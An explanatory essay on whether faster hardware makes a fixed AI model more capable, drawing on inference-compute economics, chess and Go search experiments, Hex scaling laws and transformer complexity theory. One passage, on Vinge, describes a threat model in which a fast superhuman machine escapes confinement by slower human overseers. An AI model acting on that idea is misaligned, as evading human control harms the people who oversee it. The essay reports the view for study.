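# Whether Faster Hardware Makes the Same AI System More Capable

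## What a hardware upgrade changes in a finished AI system

A large language model produces text by running its input through a long calculation. Its developer fixes the numbers used in this calculation during training, then copies them to the computers that serve the model to users. Those computers change more often than the model does. A company may move to newer chips, buy more of the old kind, or pay less for each hour of use, all without changing the model. Whether an upgrade makes the model more capable or only faster matters because forecasts of AI progress, some laws, and several developers' safety rules treat capability as a property of a particular model.

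In August 2026, for example, OpenAI began offering its model GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the new service runs up to 14 times faster than the standard one. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's own site, says the speed comes "without any quality compromise", but this is a seller's claim rather than the result of an independent test. In the Help Net Security article, OpenAI says that research teams that might have launched experiments overnight could complete several rounds in one working day. If the quality claim holds, the faster hardware lets a team get more results in a day without changing the quality of each answer.

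Some vocabulary is needed to say what has changed. The architecture of a model is its design, such as the number and type of its layers. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets within that design. Two models can share an architecture and differ greatly in ability because their weights differ. Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. To get the next token the computer runs the input through all the layers, which engineers call a forward pass, then adds the token to the text and runs the layers again. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe the two phases of this work: the machine processes the whole prompt in parallel, but it must write the answer one token at a time. The weights stay frozen throughout. (A few experimental methods do adjust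 weights during use. A system that does so is no longer running the same finished model.)

Engineers measure computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and the rate of computation in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total used to produce the weights, and inference compute is what the finished model uses on a task. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, and running the model takes about 2 × N FLOP per token (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023, *Trading off compute in training and inference*). The factor of two arises because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*).

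The last part is the scaffold, or harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Systems use much of their extra inference compute through this software. Raschka notes in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* that developers often build methods for using more compute into the scaffold without changing the model.

### Three meanings of "base intelligence"

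A faster computer leaves a model's base intelligence unchanged, if that means its ability in a single forward pass. The weights and the input determine the calculation, and a faster chip does the same multiplications in less time. Apart from small rounding differences, the model assigns the same probability to each possible next token.

The phrase could also refer to what the model achieves with a fixed token budget, the most tokens it may use on one attempt at a task. Suppose an evaluator allows 100,000 tokens for reasoning, notes and tool calls. The success rate then depends on the scaffold as well as the weights, since a scaffold that wastes half the budget will do worse than one that doesn't. Faster hardware shortens the evaluator's wait but doesn't change the success rate, unless the test has a time limit. If a test allows one hour instead of 100,000 tokens, the hardware determines how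 many tokens the model can use.

Or base intelligence might mean the best the model can do within its user's budget of time or money. Chips determine how many tokens the user gets per hour or per dollar, so at any given moment that best is "fixed by hardware", and an upgrade raises it. Someone who says the weights set the limit and someone who expects an upgrade to raise it can both be right, because the first is talking about a single forward pass and the second about what the model can do within a budget.

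Villalobos and Atkinson noted in 2023 that one set of weights can have several levels of ability in practice, depending on how much computation is used to run it. A company that serves a model to the public has an incentive to keep the cost of each answer low, while its own staff, or a handful of customers, could run the same model with far more computation. For tasks that break into smaller steps, they estimated that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute could substitute for about 100 times more training compute. The estimate is rough and based on older systems. They also expected the exchange to work less well for tasks that need specific factual knowledge. Longer reasoning will not supply a fact that is missing from the weights, though a scaffold with a search tool might find it.

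An upgrade can give users more output in a fixed time but less for a fixed amount of money. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 ran 2.5 times faster than the standard mode for up to six times the price, with the same quality according to Anthropic. A programmer with an hour to fix a fault would get 2.5 times as many tokens in fast mode. But $150 would buy one million output tokens in fast mode and six million in standard mode, so the faster service is worse for a programmer limited by money rather than time.

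### Four ways an upgrade acts on the same weights

Most obviously, faster hardware lets the model generate more tokens in the same time. The model can reason at greater length before a deadline, or try an approach, look at the result and try another. Raschka points out that a response twice as long takes twice the compute, so a machine twice as fast can give the longer response with no extra wait.

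Better or additional hardware can also run more copies of the system at once. Copies on the same chips can share one set of weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a chip generating text for a single user must reload the weights from memory for each token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time. Operators therefore process requests in batches, so that each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. Extra copies help with work that can be divided, such as a hundred separate bug reports or ten independent attempts at one problem. They help less with a long proof, where each step depends on the one before it.

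More memory allows longer inputs. While generating text, the computer keeps a record of every token so far, called the key-value cache, which grows with the combined length of input and output. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) reports that Mistral-7B, a small open model, has 14.5 gigabytes of weights and needs about 1.07 gigabytes of cache for a text of 8,192 tokens. Not counting working space, a card with 24 gigabytes has room for the weights and eight such texts, and a card with 80 gigabytes has room for the weights and about sixty. The operator can instead use the space for fewer, longer texts, up to the maximum length the model was built for. A programming assistant that can take in a whole project may then solve a problem that it could not solve from one file, with no change in its weights.

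Finally, an upgrade may change the arithmetic precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store and multiply each number. Fewer bits mean less data to move. On the L4, an inexpensive Nvidia card, Chen cut the time per token for a model of about 7 billion weights from 62 to 17 milliseconds by storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Two other software packages with 4-bit weights took 45 and 59 milliseconds, so the gain came as much from the software as from the format. Precision needs separate treatment because it changes the calculation itself, and Cankaya found it to be among the largest sources of difference between outputs.

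Using new hardware to train a new model is a different case. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens. By the rule above, training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, 10,000 chips would finish in a little over 17 days. With chips twice as fast, the developer could finish in half the time, or train on twice as many tokens and get different weights. Those weights may well do more in a single forward pass, but they belong to a new model, even if it has the same declared architecture as the old one. A company that uses extra memory to run a larger model has also switched to a different model. Ma and Patterson expect one proposed kind of memory, with ten times the capacity, to make much bigger models affordable. That would be progress in AI systems generally, but it would not improve any individual system.

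### Doubling the speed: a worked example

Take a finished model with 100 billion active weights. "Active" is there because many recent models use only part of their weights for any one token, and only that part counts towards the cost. At 2 FLOP per weight, each token costs 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Hardware that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s then produces

4 × 10^14 ÷ 2 × 10^11 = 2,000 tokens a second,

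or 7.2 million an hour. Hardware twice as fast produces 14.4 million. The rule undercounts when the text is long, since each new token must also be compared with all the earlier ones. Cankaya puts the point where this comparison costs as much as the largest block of ordinary weight calculations at about three times the width of the model (the length of the list of numbers with which it represents a token). For a width of 10,000, that is about 30,000 tokens.

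The benefit of the extra 7.2 million tokens depends on the model's capability curve, which plots its success rate against the inference compute it may use. Suppose, for illustration, that the success rate on some set of tasks rises by 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens (measured slopes differ across models and tasks). Multiplying the tokens by k then adds 12 × log10(k) points. Since log10(2) is about 0.30, doubling the tokens adds about 3.6 points. A model that solved 40% of the tasks in an hour would now solve a little under 44%.

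| Speed of hardware | Tokens in one hour | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.2 million | 0 |
| 2 times | 14.4 million | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 28.8 million | 7.2 |
| 10 times | 72 million | 12 |
| 14 times | 100.8 million | 13.8 |

On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain requires multiplying the token budget by the same factor, so each takes more additional tokens than the last. The first 3.6 points take 7.2 million additional tokens and the next 3.6 take 14.4 million. One possible explanation is that tasks vary greatly in difficulty, with some needing only a few thousand tokens and others many millions, so doubling the budget brings few more within reach. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) arrives at a function of the logarithm of inference compute for one technique, in which a model makes many attempts and a checker picks out a correct one. It also cites sharply diminishing returns on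 the time horizon, which measures the longest tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person.

Success rates cannot keep rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, because they cannot exceed 100% and some tasks remain unsolved at any budget. The 12-point slope could describe only the middle of a curve. A hardware upgrade can still matter in some settings. A fourteenfold increase in hardware speed is nearly four doublings, and even a few points may matter a great deal if a safety rule was meant to keep a model from being able to do the tasks in question.

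The example also treats arithmetic as the only limit, but real systems are often limited first by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Stored at one byte each, the 100 billion weights fill 100 gigabytes. The memory of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, delivers at most 3,350 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a machine can read through the weights about 33 times a second, so it can write at most about 33 tokens a second for a single user by the ordinary method. The example's 2,000 tokens a second is a total over a large batch of texts. An upgrade that doubled only the arithmetic rate would not raise the single user's limit. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic rate of Nvidia's chips, on one standard measure, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

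Generation speed also rises less than memory bandwidth does. Chen ran the same small models on several cards and found that the H100, which has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4, typically used only 27% of it, while the L4 used 81% of its own. The H100 was therefore a little under four times as fast. Part of the loss came from the time the main processor took to start each small operation, which takes up a larger share of the total on a faster card. For large models spread over many chips, Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that generation speed grows roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, because network delays between chips take up much of the time. Doubling bandwidth would then make the model about 26% faster, which adds 1.2 points on the illustrative slope.

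## Speed against quality of mind, and the test of chess and Go programs

Writers on AI were asking whether a faster mind is a better one decades before anyone moved a language model to new chips. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave one of the best-known answers in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine safely confined, and asked readers to imagine themselves imprisoned at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year for the prisoners is about 32 seconds for the masters. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would find a way out. Vinge called this speed advantage "weak superhumanity" because the prisoners think as humans do, only faster.

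Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He admitted that he couldn't say precisely what it would be like. Instead, he imagined a computer running a dog's mind many times faster than normal and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times the normal rate, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours. Vinge plainly expected the answer to be no, though he gave no argument beyond the example. The example is persuasive because a dog doesn't seem to be short of time, and it still never learns what a calendar is for.

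The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves with more minds or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster at ordinary tasks. New hardware directly supplies speed and extra copies, and speed is useful for more kinds of task than extra copies are. In the summary's example, a person running at ten times the normal rate would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner.

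Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually produce the others. For instance, a fast human-level mind could use its extra time to design a mind of higher quality. That mind would be a new system, just as a retrained model is. Five years before the book, Bostrom had suggested in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power and memory.

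### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, denies that any kind of mind is above the human kind in the way that ours is above a dog's. He gave his reasons in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. His claim is about what a mind can do in principle, including science and art, and he accepts that one mind may be much faster than another.

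Deutsch holds that the brain is a universal computer, meaning that with enough time and memory it could run any program that any other computer can run. A small universal machine can imitate a large one by working through the same steps more slowly and storing the results as it goes, so the two differ only in speed and memory. If the brain is universal, those are also the only hardware limits on human thought, and people can add more of both. Deutsch argues that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, humans can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

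Deutsch then considers the idea that some thoughts need special hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that beings elsewhere might understand things that humans never could, just as humans understand quantum mechanics and apes do not, and that no add-on to the human brain would change this. Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain affects the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. He argues that an artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person who lacked the part could be given a replacement.

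Deutsch attributes the remaining differences in ability to software and knowledge. Patel asked whether adults who cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence could learn to create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, but that some would first have to learn a great deal of the surrounding culture. He mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to go through the learning. According to Deutsch, the man hasn't acquired the program for speaking Mandarin, but nothing about his brain prevents him from doing so.

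Even if all of this is right, it does not show that a hardware upgrade makes a given system more capable in kind. Universality concerns the programs a machine could run, and an upgrade doesn't change the program it is running. An old laptop is a universal computer, within the limits of its memory, and could run a chess program, but doubling its clock speed won't install one. Deutsch attributes the important differences between minds to what he calls software. In a finished AI model that includes the weights, which new chips don't change.

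Deutsch told Patel that an ape could in principle carry a human intellect, but only after intricate changes to its neurons. He thinks a wolf chasing a rabbit through unfamiliar trees is running a very sophisticated program from its genes, and that another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. Running that program faster would produce the same behaviour sooner. Deutsch and Vinge therefore seem to agree that a sped-up dog would run into a limit, but they disagree about whether a sped-up human would too. Deutsch thinks not, because humans can create new explanations and so keep changing their own software.

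### Finite memory and problems that grow too fast

The theory of universal computers assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A computer with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, it must return to an earlier state within 2^n steps and then repeat itself. Running it faster only makes the repetition start sooner. Vinge made a similar point about immortality, arguing that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a tape loop.

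In practice 2^n is so large that repetition is seldom a problem. A more common problem is that a task's intermediate results may not fit in memory, and then no increase in speed will finish it. Deutsch's answer is to add memory, as people already do with paper and disks. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of human brains so easily. It is easier to add speed and memory to computers, but the program must be able to use them.

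Computational complexity raises a different objection. Some problems are solvable in principle, but the number of steps they need grows very quickly with their size. Deutsch himself gives the example of the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. For n cities there are (n − 1)! ÷ 2 possible trips. With 20 cities that is about 6 × 10^16, and a machine that checked a billion trips a second would need nearly two years. Each extra city multiplies the work by 20 or more, so a machine a million times faster could handle only 24 cities in the same time.

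This makes "only a matter of speed" a weaker claim than it sounds. Being able to run a program is of little use if the task needs more steps than any machine could take in the age of the universe. Deutsch can reply that every other being faces the same limit, and that he claimed only that humans could match any of them. He can also say that nobody has to check every trip. Mathematicians have found much better methods for the travelling salesman problem, and a slow computer with a good method beats a fast one that tries everything. But using a better method means changing the program, which faster hardware does not do.

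### Belle against itself

No one can speed up a dog's mind a million times, but a similar experiment is easy with a game program. Researchers leave the program unchanged, let one copy calculate further than another, and count the games each wins.

They usually report the result in Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player who is d points stronger should score, on average,

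1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%.

Ken Thompson did the early experiments with Belle, a chess machine that he and Joe Condon began building at Bell Laboratories in 1977. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle's special circuits could examine 160,000 positions a second by 1980. Its builders relied on this speed instead of imitating how people recognise patterns on the board. Belle went through the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to a chosen depth. It then scored the final positions and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best option. IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become* records that Belle searched four plies (single moves by one player) deep at first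 and eight when it won its first championship in 1978. In 1983 it became the first computer to earn the title of master.

Ernst Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed Thompson's experiments with the chess program Belle. The first, published in 1982, used 20-game matches between versions that differed by one ply, at search depths from three to eight plies. Each extra ply added 246 rating points on average, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking with depth. In the second, published with Condon in 1983, versions searching four to nine plies played 300 games. The average gain was 217 points per ply, and it may have shrunk slightly from six plies onwards.

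Each extra ply takes much more work, because the number of positions multiplies. If the work grows about 5.5 times with each ply, searching one ply deeper in the same time takes nearly two and a half doublings of speed, so 246 points per ply comes to 100 points per doubling. Another experiment in Heinz's review measured the effect of hardware directly. In 1994 Mysliwietz gave versions of his program Zugzwang different numbers of processors, so that each searched about twice as fast as the one before. Over nine doublings, the average gain was 109 points per doubling.

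Heinz considered the statistical evidence weak. A score of 75% in a 20-game match suggests a lead of 191 rating points, but by his formula the 95% range runs from about 40 points to about 480. Ranges that wide made it impossible to tell whether the eighth ply was worth as much as the fourth. He also noted that it was an open question how large the rating differences from self-play really are, since a program may gain more against a shallower copy of itself than against a different opponent.

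He therefore ran a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. In seven matches totaling 14,650 games, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other.

| Depths in plies | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
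| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The deeper copy was stronger in every match, which supports the main result of the Belle experiments. But its advantage halved between the seventh ply and the twelfth, and Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that the returns were diminishing. As depth increased, the deeper copy won fewer games and drew more, while its share of losses hardly changed. This is probably because a copy that already searches 11 plies ahead makes few mistakes that a copy searching 12 can exploit.

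### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

Go has far more possible moves at each turn than chess, so Belle's method of trying them all is infeasible there. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, which used two kinds of trained neural network. "Policy networks" suggested promising moves, and "value networks" estimated who was winning. As with Belle, more computation allowed more search, but AlphaGo concentrated that search on the lines of play its networks rated highly.

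The DeepMind team ran AlphaGo on a single machine, with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), and on many machines at once. The larger system used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, an online summary that shares the paper's title. The larger system won 77% of its games against the single machine.

The larger system's 77% score against the single machine corresponds to a lead of about 210 Elo points. It had 22 times as many GPUs, or roughly four and a half doublings, so each doubling added about 47 points. That is less than half of what Zugzwang gained per doubling in chess. The comparison is loose because the games and opponents differ, and a program spread over many machines loses some time to communication. Even so, the large cluster did not turn AlphaGo into a different class of player, since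 the single machine still won nearly a quarter of the games.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned without any human games. DeepMind (2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. This result does not isolate the effect of computation, because AlphaGo Zero had new weights and a different design. A better test is to compare the finished AlphaGo Zero with and without its search. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network ranked highest after one pass.

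By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though no one played that many games. Both used the same weights. Testing only a single pass of the network would have badly underestimated the system, and someone who saw only the full program might have credited the network with strength that came from the search.

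The search had also helped produce those weights. During training, the program played against itself using search, and the network learned from the results. The search chose better moves than the network could choose alone, the network learned to imitate them, and the next round of search started from a better network. The network's strength in a single pass therefore came partly from the searches run during training.

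### The exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far computation during play could replace computation during training. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex can be played on boards of any size, and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones could therefore measure every agent against perfect play, which he set at zero Elo.

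He trained about 200 models of different sizes with the AlphaZero method, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero's, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each search during training built a tree of 64 nodes, where a node is one position the search examines. Over most of the range between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games.

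Next, Jones took snapshots trained for the 9-by-9 board and changed only the size of the search during play, from a single node up to 512. Larger searches made the same snapshot substantially stronger. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) replots the results for one of his networks and reports that each node takes about 4.1 million FLOP, so a search of 512 nodes takes about 2 billion FLOP a move. The search in training stayed at 64 nodes, so the whole difference in strength across those results comes from computation during play.

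Jones compared agents of equal strength and found that one trained with ten times more compute needed about a fifteenth as much compute during play. Conversely, with the same time for each move, a snapshot on a machine 15 times faster could match one with ten times its training. By the same rule, doubling the speed would be worth about 1.8 times as much training.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute during a game than during training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. He suggested that this was because training has to improve a network for every position that might come up, while a search during play only has to find a good move in the current position.

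Training and search can replace each other only within limits. An agent must search at least one node, so once a network plays well enough in one pass, further training cannot reduce the compute it uses during play. As a snapshot's search grows, its strength rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, and no agent can do better than perfect play. The figure of 15 to 10 also comes from one game on one size of board. Villalobos and Atkinson's rough estimate for language models, made two years later, was less favourable to compute at the time of use.

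*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) tested the same kind of agent on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the growth of strength with training compute in these games as similar to what Jones found. But AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both fell well below the 2022 paper's curve. That paper warns that the law may not hold for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), which have larger boards and many more moves to choose from.

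### Why extra steps became strength

Faster hardware made these programs stronger because their search could use the extra steps. Each additional node let the program examine a new position and combine the result with what it had already found. A program that looked up its moves in a fixed table would have returned the same moves sooner, without playing any better.

Chess, Go and Hex programs also had a clear test of success. The rules determine who has won, so a program could compare two lines of play by where they led. Before the end of the game it had to rely on an estimate, but a deeper search used that estimate later in the game, when less was uncertain. In a finite game such as Hex, a program that searched every line to the end would play perfectly even if its estimates were worthless. Most games are too large to search completely, but this extreme case explains why extra computation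 kept improving the programs' play.

Nobody knows of a comparable procedure in a dog's mind that would lead to a human insight, so the game results are compatible with Vinge's example. But they show that an outside observer can't easily tell speed from quality of mind. To an opponent, a copy of Belle that searched eight plies deep would have seemed to understand threats that a three-ply copy missed, though both used the same method to evaluate positions.

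The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones a simple model that fits the Hex results. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times out of three, which is close to what Jones observed. Jones treated the match as a possible coincidence. If the model is roughly right, though, extra compute gives a program more draws from the same pool, and the pool depends on the program, so a dog's mind run faster might still never produce a human insight.

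The quality of the program also affects how quickly the gains shrink. Guid and Bratko studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games with three chess programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that the diminishing returns from deeper search depended partly on which side stood better and partly on how well the program judged positions. The same increase in speed can therefore help one program more than another.

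When time per move is limited, hardware speed may also affect which network a developer should choose. A small network is weaker in one pass but allows more search in the time available, and *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* gives this as a reason to prefer one. On a faster machine, a larger network might have time for enough search to become the better choice, but the developer would then be running a different set of weights.

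## A transformer's single pass and its written-out reasoning

Unlike the game programs, a language model does not search within a forward pass. Nearly all current models are transformers, which run the input through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer works on the numbers the previous layer produced, so the chip must finish one layer before starting the next. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in leading models at "probably around 100". A model with 100 layers needs the same 100 sequential steps for each token on any chip. A faster chip finishes those steps sooner but does not add any.

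The chip processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel within each layer, so a longer prompt does not increase the number of sequential steps, which researchers call the depth of a computation. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the leading models cannot solve a complex problem in one go.

### The limits of a fixed number of layers

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to find out which problems a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve. A circuit here is a set of simple gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes yes-or-no values as inputs and outputs one. A threshold gate outputs "yes" when at least a certain number of its inputs are "yes". A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

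The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It includes nontrivial problems such as multiplying and dividing long numbers.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Their main assumption is that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside the model has at most a constant times log n bits. That is enough to record a position in the text, but too few to encode the whole text in one number. Earlier proofs that transformers could run any program had allowed infinitely precise numbers, which no chip provides.

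The theorem covers every possible setting of the weights, so better training cannot remove the limit. For example, no such transformer can always tell in a single pass whether a list of facts and if-then rules contains a contradiction. This holds only if TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most theorists believe it is smaller, but nobody has proved it. The limit also applies only to giving exact answers on inputs of every length, so a real model might still handle all the short lists its users give it.

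More precise arithmetic probably would not lift the limit. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, extended the result to precision far beyond what is practical. Rounding complicates this, because real chips round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) accounted for this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They found that a model using a constant number of bits has an even tighter limit than TC0 and, on long enough inputs, cannot tell whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. They left open whether the TC0 limit holds under this kind of rounding for floating-point numbers whose number of bits grows with log n.

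### Following five objects through a thousand swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, are in places 1 to 5, and each instruction in a list is to swap the objects in two of those places.

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap places 1 and 4 | D E C B A |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | D E A B C |

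The task is easy for a model that writes out the new arrangement after each swap, because each step requires only the previous arrangement and the next instruction. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so each could be a single token. A thousand swaps take a thousand such steps, but the difficulty of each step stays the same.

A model that must answer at once has to work out the final arrangement within its layers. It has too few layers to apply a thousand swaps one at a time, but it could merge them in pairs. The first two swaps in the table amount to one rearrangement: the object in place 1 goes to place 5, the object in place 5 goes to place 2, and the object in place 2 goes to place 1. Merging all neighbouring pairs at once turns 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements. Merging those in pairs leaves 250, and ten rounds in all reduce the list to one rearrangement. A list of a million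 swaps needs 20 rounds.

The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any in a class called NC1, in which circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists think some problems in NC1 lie outside TC0. If they are right, every transformer has a list length beyond which a single pass must sometimes fail.

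That length could be enormous. If each layer did one round of merging, 100 layers could handle 2^100 swaps, more than any computer could store. On lists of ordinary length, a model is more likely to fail because it didn't learn to merge the swaps during training than because it has too few layers.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a general version of the task, in which each instruction can be any rearrangement of the five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing among five objects. Models trained to write out each intermediate arrangement could solve the task. To test whether the extra information in training explained the difference, the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements as well, but did not let them read those answers back. These models also did poorly, which suggests that the benefit came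 from reading the steps back and not just from the extra training information.

### How many written steps a problem needs

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes for itself before answering. It adds depth because each token the model outputs becomes part of its next input, so a result that has been through all the layers can go through them again. The content of the tokens matters too, because a token such as a dot carries no intermediate result from one pass to the next. Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only a row of dots, as long as a useful chain would have been, and did no better than when it answered immediately.

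*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n. The paper starts with a number of steps proportional to log n, which is about ten (times some constant) for an input of 1,000 tokens. So few steps add little at most, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem where they would help.

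Li and colleagues explain why, in the settings they studied, a model that writes only a few reasoning steps stays within the same limits as a model that writes none. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, so a wide circuit of fixed depth can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. A thousand such tokens can form 2^1000 chains, far too many to try.

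If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can do the swap task, with the 120 arrangements as its states. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P when the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of n. Li and colleagues reached a similar result by having the model evaluate a circuit, writing the output of one gate at each step. A circuit with a million gates then takes about a million written steps, however few layers the model has.

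In general, a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in t written steps. The number of written steps therefore acts much like the running time of an ordinary program. With unlimited written steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field. Such a transformer is therefore a universal computer in Deutsch's sense.

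Both proofs make some technical assumptions. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention (the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens) and slightly change how each layer rescales its inputs.

The time the steps take depends on the hardware. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. A number of steps proportional to n² is enough for this. If the number is exactly n², an input of 1,000 tokens needs a million steps. An H100 running a model with 100 billion weights could write at most about 33 tokens a second for a single user, so the answer would take more than eight hours. Hardware ten times as fast would take about 50 minutes, provided the model could handle a text that long. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes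 is probably impractical.

### Problems that more chips do not shorten

If a model works through a single list of swaps by writing one step per swap, running more copies of the model does not finish the list sooner, because each step needs the arrangement from the step before. A machine that generates each token in half the time would halve the wait.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many important problems need more sequential steps, which extra parallel computation cannot replace. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

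Their formal definition of "serial" is stricter than the everyday sense. A problem counts as parallel if threshold circuits of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, and as inherently serial otherwise. Li and colleagues call the swap problem inherently serial, but it is parallel by this definition because merging the swaps in pairs takes about log n rounds.

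A better example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a general method for skipping to a much later row would let parallel machines shorten the computation for every problem in P. Theorists consider that very unlikely, though they have not ruled it out. Liu and colleagues make a similar case for predicting the motion of many colliding bodies.

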